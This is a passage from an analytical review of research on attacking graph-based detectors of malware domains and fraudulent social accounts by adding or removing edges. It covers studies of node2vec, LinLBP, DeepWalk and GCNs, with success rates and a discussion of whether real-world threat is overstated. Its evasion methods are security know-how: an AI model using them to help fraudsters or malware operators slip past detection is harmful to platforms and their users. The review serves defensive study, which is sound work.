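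In the first attack, the malware looks up a harmless-looking name for every malicious one, so each false name has the same neighbours in the graph as a malicious one. The weakest attacker knew how the detector worked but had only public information and data from its own infected computers. It built false names mostly from common English words and popular web terms. Stronger attackers also had traffic from a university network or the defender's entire dataset, but the attack didn't need this extra data. The table gives the share of malware groups that the classifier labelled correctly against the weakest attacker.

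| Grouping method | Before | After the attack | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 99.6% | 0% | – |
| Community detection | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| node2vec | 89% | 0.8% | 98% |

The embedding arguably worked correctly here. The same computers looked up both the false names and the malicious ones, so a method based on neighbours should group them together. The classifier failed because its training data contained no such mixed groups. After Chen, Monrose and colleagues retrained it on attacked groups from the SVD, its performance recovered on the other two methods, although the embedding was no more robust than before. The fall from 89% to 0.8% is therefore a failure of the whole system and doesn't show that a random-walk embedding misplaced the malicious names.

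Retraining covers only the kind of noise the defender has already seen, and it raised the false positive rate for one malware family from 0.32% to 1.64%.

The attack also made most of the infected computers hardly more conspicuous. About 91% of them already looked up more unregistered names than 95% of all computers did, so doubling their lookups barely changed their rank. The other 9% stood out more, rising on average from the 70th percentile to the 89th.

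The second attack removes edges. The malware uses fewer names, or has fewer computers look up each one, until the group is too small for the embedding to represent well. For one group of 618 names and ten computers, about 71% of the possible reductions hid the group from node2vec. But the attack worked reliably only if the malware kept 40 names or fewer, or had only one computer look up each name. The operator would lose most of the spare names that make such malware hard to shut down. Deletion is a weak attack on citation graphs, but here the attacker controls the edges and can delete hundreds.

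Chen, Monrose and colleagues also describe a malware family in the traffic, Pykspa, that created false edges. It looked up two sets of generated domain names and a list of harmless ones. Its developers may have wanted to hide the real names, or to detect researchers who answer false lookups. The reimplemented detector still identified Pykspa.

### Fake accounts on social graphs

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, studied an attacker who wants fraudulent accounts to pass as normal. Their largest graph has 21.3 million Twitter users and 265 million edges between users who follow each other. They labeled 145,183 suspended accounts as fraudulent and about 2.6 million active ones as normal, so the normal group could include fraudulent accounts that Twitter had missed.

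The attack targets linearised loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), which spreads known labels along edges without a neural network. Wang and Gong note that companies had deployed methods of this general type to detect malware and fraudulent users. LinLBP gives each account $u$ a score

$$p_u = q_u + w\sum_{v\in N(u)} p_v$$

where $q_u$ is positive for accounts known to be fraudulent, negative for those known to be normal and 0 for the rest, and $w$ is the same small weight for every edge. An account with a score below zero counts as normal. Unlike a GCN, LinLBP doesn't divide by the degree, so a new edge doesn't dilute the old ones. An account with many fraudulent neighbours needs enough normal ones to outweigh them.

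The attacker had 100 target accounts and could change up to 20 edges at each. In one version, every change cost the same. In another, an edge between two fraudulent accounts cost 1, an edge to one of 100 hijacked normal accounts cost 10, and an edge to any other normal account cost 100. These costs are invented, and the attacker tries to keep the total low but has no fixed limit. The table gives the share of targets that each method missed when the targets formed a connected group.

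| Method and graph | Before | Equal costs | Unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP, Twitter | 0% | 88% | 85% |
| LinLBP, Facebook | 0% | 94% | 68% |
| DeepWalk, Facebook | 4% | 71% | 45% |
| GCN, Facebook | 5% | 54% | 45% |
| DeepWalk, Enron emails | 23% | 70% | 45% |
| GCN, Enron emails | 28% | 58% | 52% |

The attacker chose every edge change to fool LinLBP, so the results for DeepWalk and the GCN show only how well the attack transfers to other methods. Nettack, which targets GCNs, made the GCN misclassify 64% of the target nodes in the Facebook network, but it took nine hours, compared with ten seconds for the LinLBP attack.

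On Twitter, the unequal costs made little difference. The attack still made LinLBP miss 82% of randomly chosen targets, using 1,855 changes at a total cost of 26,550. Given the cost of each type of change, at most about 250 changes can have involved a normal account that the attacker hadn't hijacked.

The attacker didn't need to know the whole graph either. On Epinions, a network of product reviewers, an attacker who knew only 20% of the normal users did almost as well as one with full knowledge. Nettack also worked when given only a small part of Cora-ML.

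Wang and Gong report no results for DeepWalk or the GCN on the Twitter graph, the only one with real fraudulent accounts. For the other graphs, they copied all the normal users, labelled the copies fraudulent and joined the two halves with 10,000 random edges. Real fraudsters are unlikely to have the same friendship patterns as ordinary users, so the figures for DeepWalk and the GCN may not apply to them. All the experiments used recorded or synthetic data rather than a live system.

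An operator might notice the attack, because the share of normal accounts that LinLBP wrongly flagged on Facebook rose from 1% to about 10%.

### Limits on changing real edges

Whether an attacker can add an edge alone depends on what the operator counts as an edge.

| Graph | Meaning of an edge | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain lookups | A computer looked up a name | An infected computer |
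| Enron emails | At least one email passed between two addresses | An email account |
| Twitter | Two users follow each other | The other user's agreement, or control of both accounts |
| Citations | One paper cites another | A new paper, since published reference lists rarely change |

A cost of 100 for connecting to an ordinary user is hard to justify for the Enron graph, because sending one email creates the edge. It makes more sense on Twitter. A fraudster can freely connect their own accounts, but those edges may lead to other suspicious accounts. The most useful edges lead to normal users, who have to follow back.

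Many normal users follow fraudsters back. About 18 million of the 265 million edges in the Twitter graph join fraudulent and normal accounts, so needing a normal user's consent doesn't stop fraudsters from getting such edges. This doesn't show that the fraudsters were trying to fool a classifier, since they could have wanted an audience.

An attacker can also create new accounts instead of changing the edges between existing ones. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated gangs that add fake accounts or reviews to protect their existing ones. They consider this more feasible because changing existing edges requires privileged access. The attack isn't strictly a structural perturbation, because the attacker adds nodes and chooses their features.

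Attackers usually know much less about a real system than they do in benchmarks. *RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who runs social bots controls only a few accounts, can't see the whole network and doesn't know how the detector works. The attacker's main feedback is whether the platform suspends an account. RL-S2V could query the model freely about its targets, but on a platform the attacker may lose an account with each failed attempt, and frequent testing can look suspicious.

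Retraining can help the attacker or the defender. Pleiades computes a new embedding from each day's traffic, so every attack on it poisons the embedding. But the operator can collect labelled examples of an attack and train the classifier on them. This returned accuracy to 98% in the domain study. Retraining helps Meta-Self, however, because the defender hasn't noticed the changed edges. So how often an operator retrains may matter less than whether someone has already found and labelled the attack.

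Operators can also use signals other than the graph, such as an account's age or the text of its posts. These signals help most when the operator computes them separately for each account. Pleiades uses the letters in domain names, but it summarises them over a whole group, so false edges that bring harmless names into the group corrupt this signal too.

### Recent work and the lack of confirmed cases

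Studies from 2025 and 2026 test more realistic attackers, but not on deployed systems. Yang and colleagues report that their method, which generates bot accounts and learns where to connect them, weakens graph-based detectors on standard bot-detection datasets. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) simulated a network of bots run by language models. Detectors based on graph neural networks had F1 scores of 60% to 70% on this network, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets. These scores come from different datasets, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of changing edges in a given graph. The simulated bots may also differ from real ones in ways that make them harder to detect.

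The two studies and the work on fraud gangs report no confirmed case of someone changing edges to fool a GCN or DeepWalk in a working fraud, recommendation or bot-detection system. Such cases would more likely appear in a company's internal records than in research papers.

The lack of published cases is also weak evidence that attacks don't happen. An account that evades detection doesn't appear in a list of suspended accounts. A company that discovers an attack has little reason to publish it, because that would reveal what its detector relies on. Even if someone finds the false edges, their purpose may be unclear. A bot might follow thousands of people to gain an audience, to look normal to a classifier, or both.

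### Whether the threat is overstated

The threat may be overstated because attackers in benchmarks have advantages that real ones lack. The exhaustive test on Cora, for example, tried every possible neighbour on the model itself, whereas a fraudster has only a few accounts, doesn't know the detector and risks suspension. The detector is also unlikely to be a plain GCN. Bahi (2026) observes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the models at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed. Choi and colleagues consider specialised fraud detectors harder to attack than ordinary graph networks, because their designers expected fraudsters to connect to normal users. Fraudsters also don't need to plan an attack on the graph if they can avoid detection by changing a profile picture or rewording a message.

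In the benchmarks, the most damaging edges are those attached to the target node, and fraudsters have the most control over their own accounts. They therefore don't need to change the rest of the network. Many normal users also accept connections from fraudulent accounts. The domain study and the fake-account study both found that attackers with limited knowledge could do nearly as much damage as fully informed ones.

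The reply is a convincing argument that such attacks are feasible, but it doesn't justify using the benchmark percentages to estimate how often real fraudsters would succeed. Unequal costs in the fake-account study reduced the share of targets that DeepWalk missed on Facebook from 71% to 45%, and real costs could be higher or lower than the invented ones. Still, a fraudster who can cheaply replace suspended accounts may be satisfied if 45% of their fake accounts escape detection.
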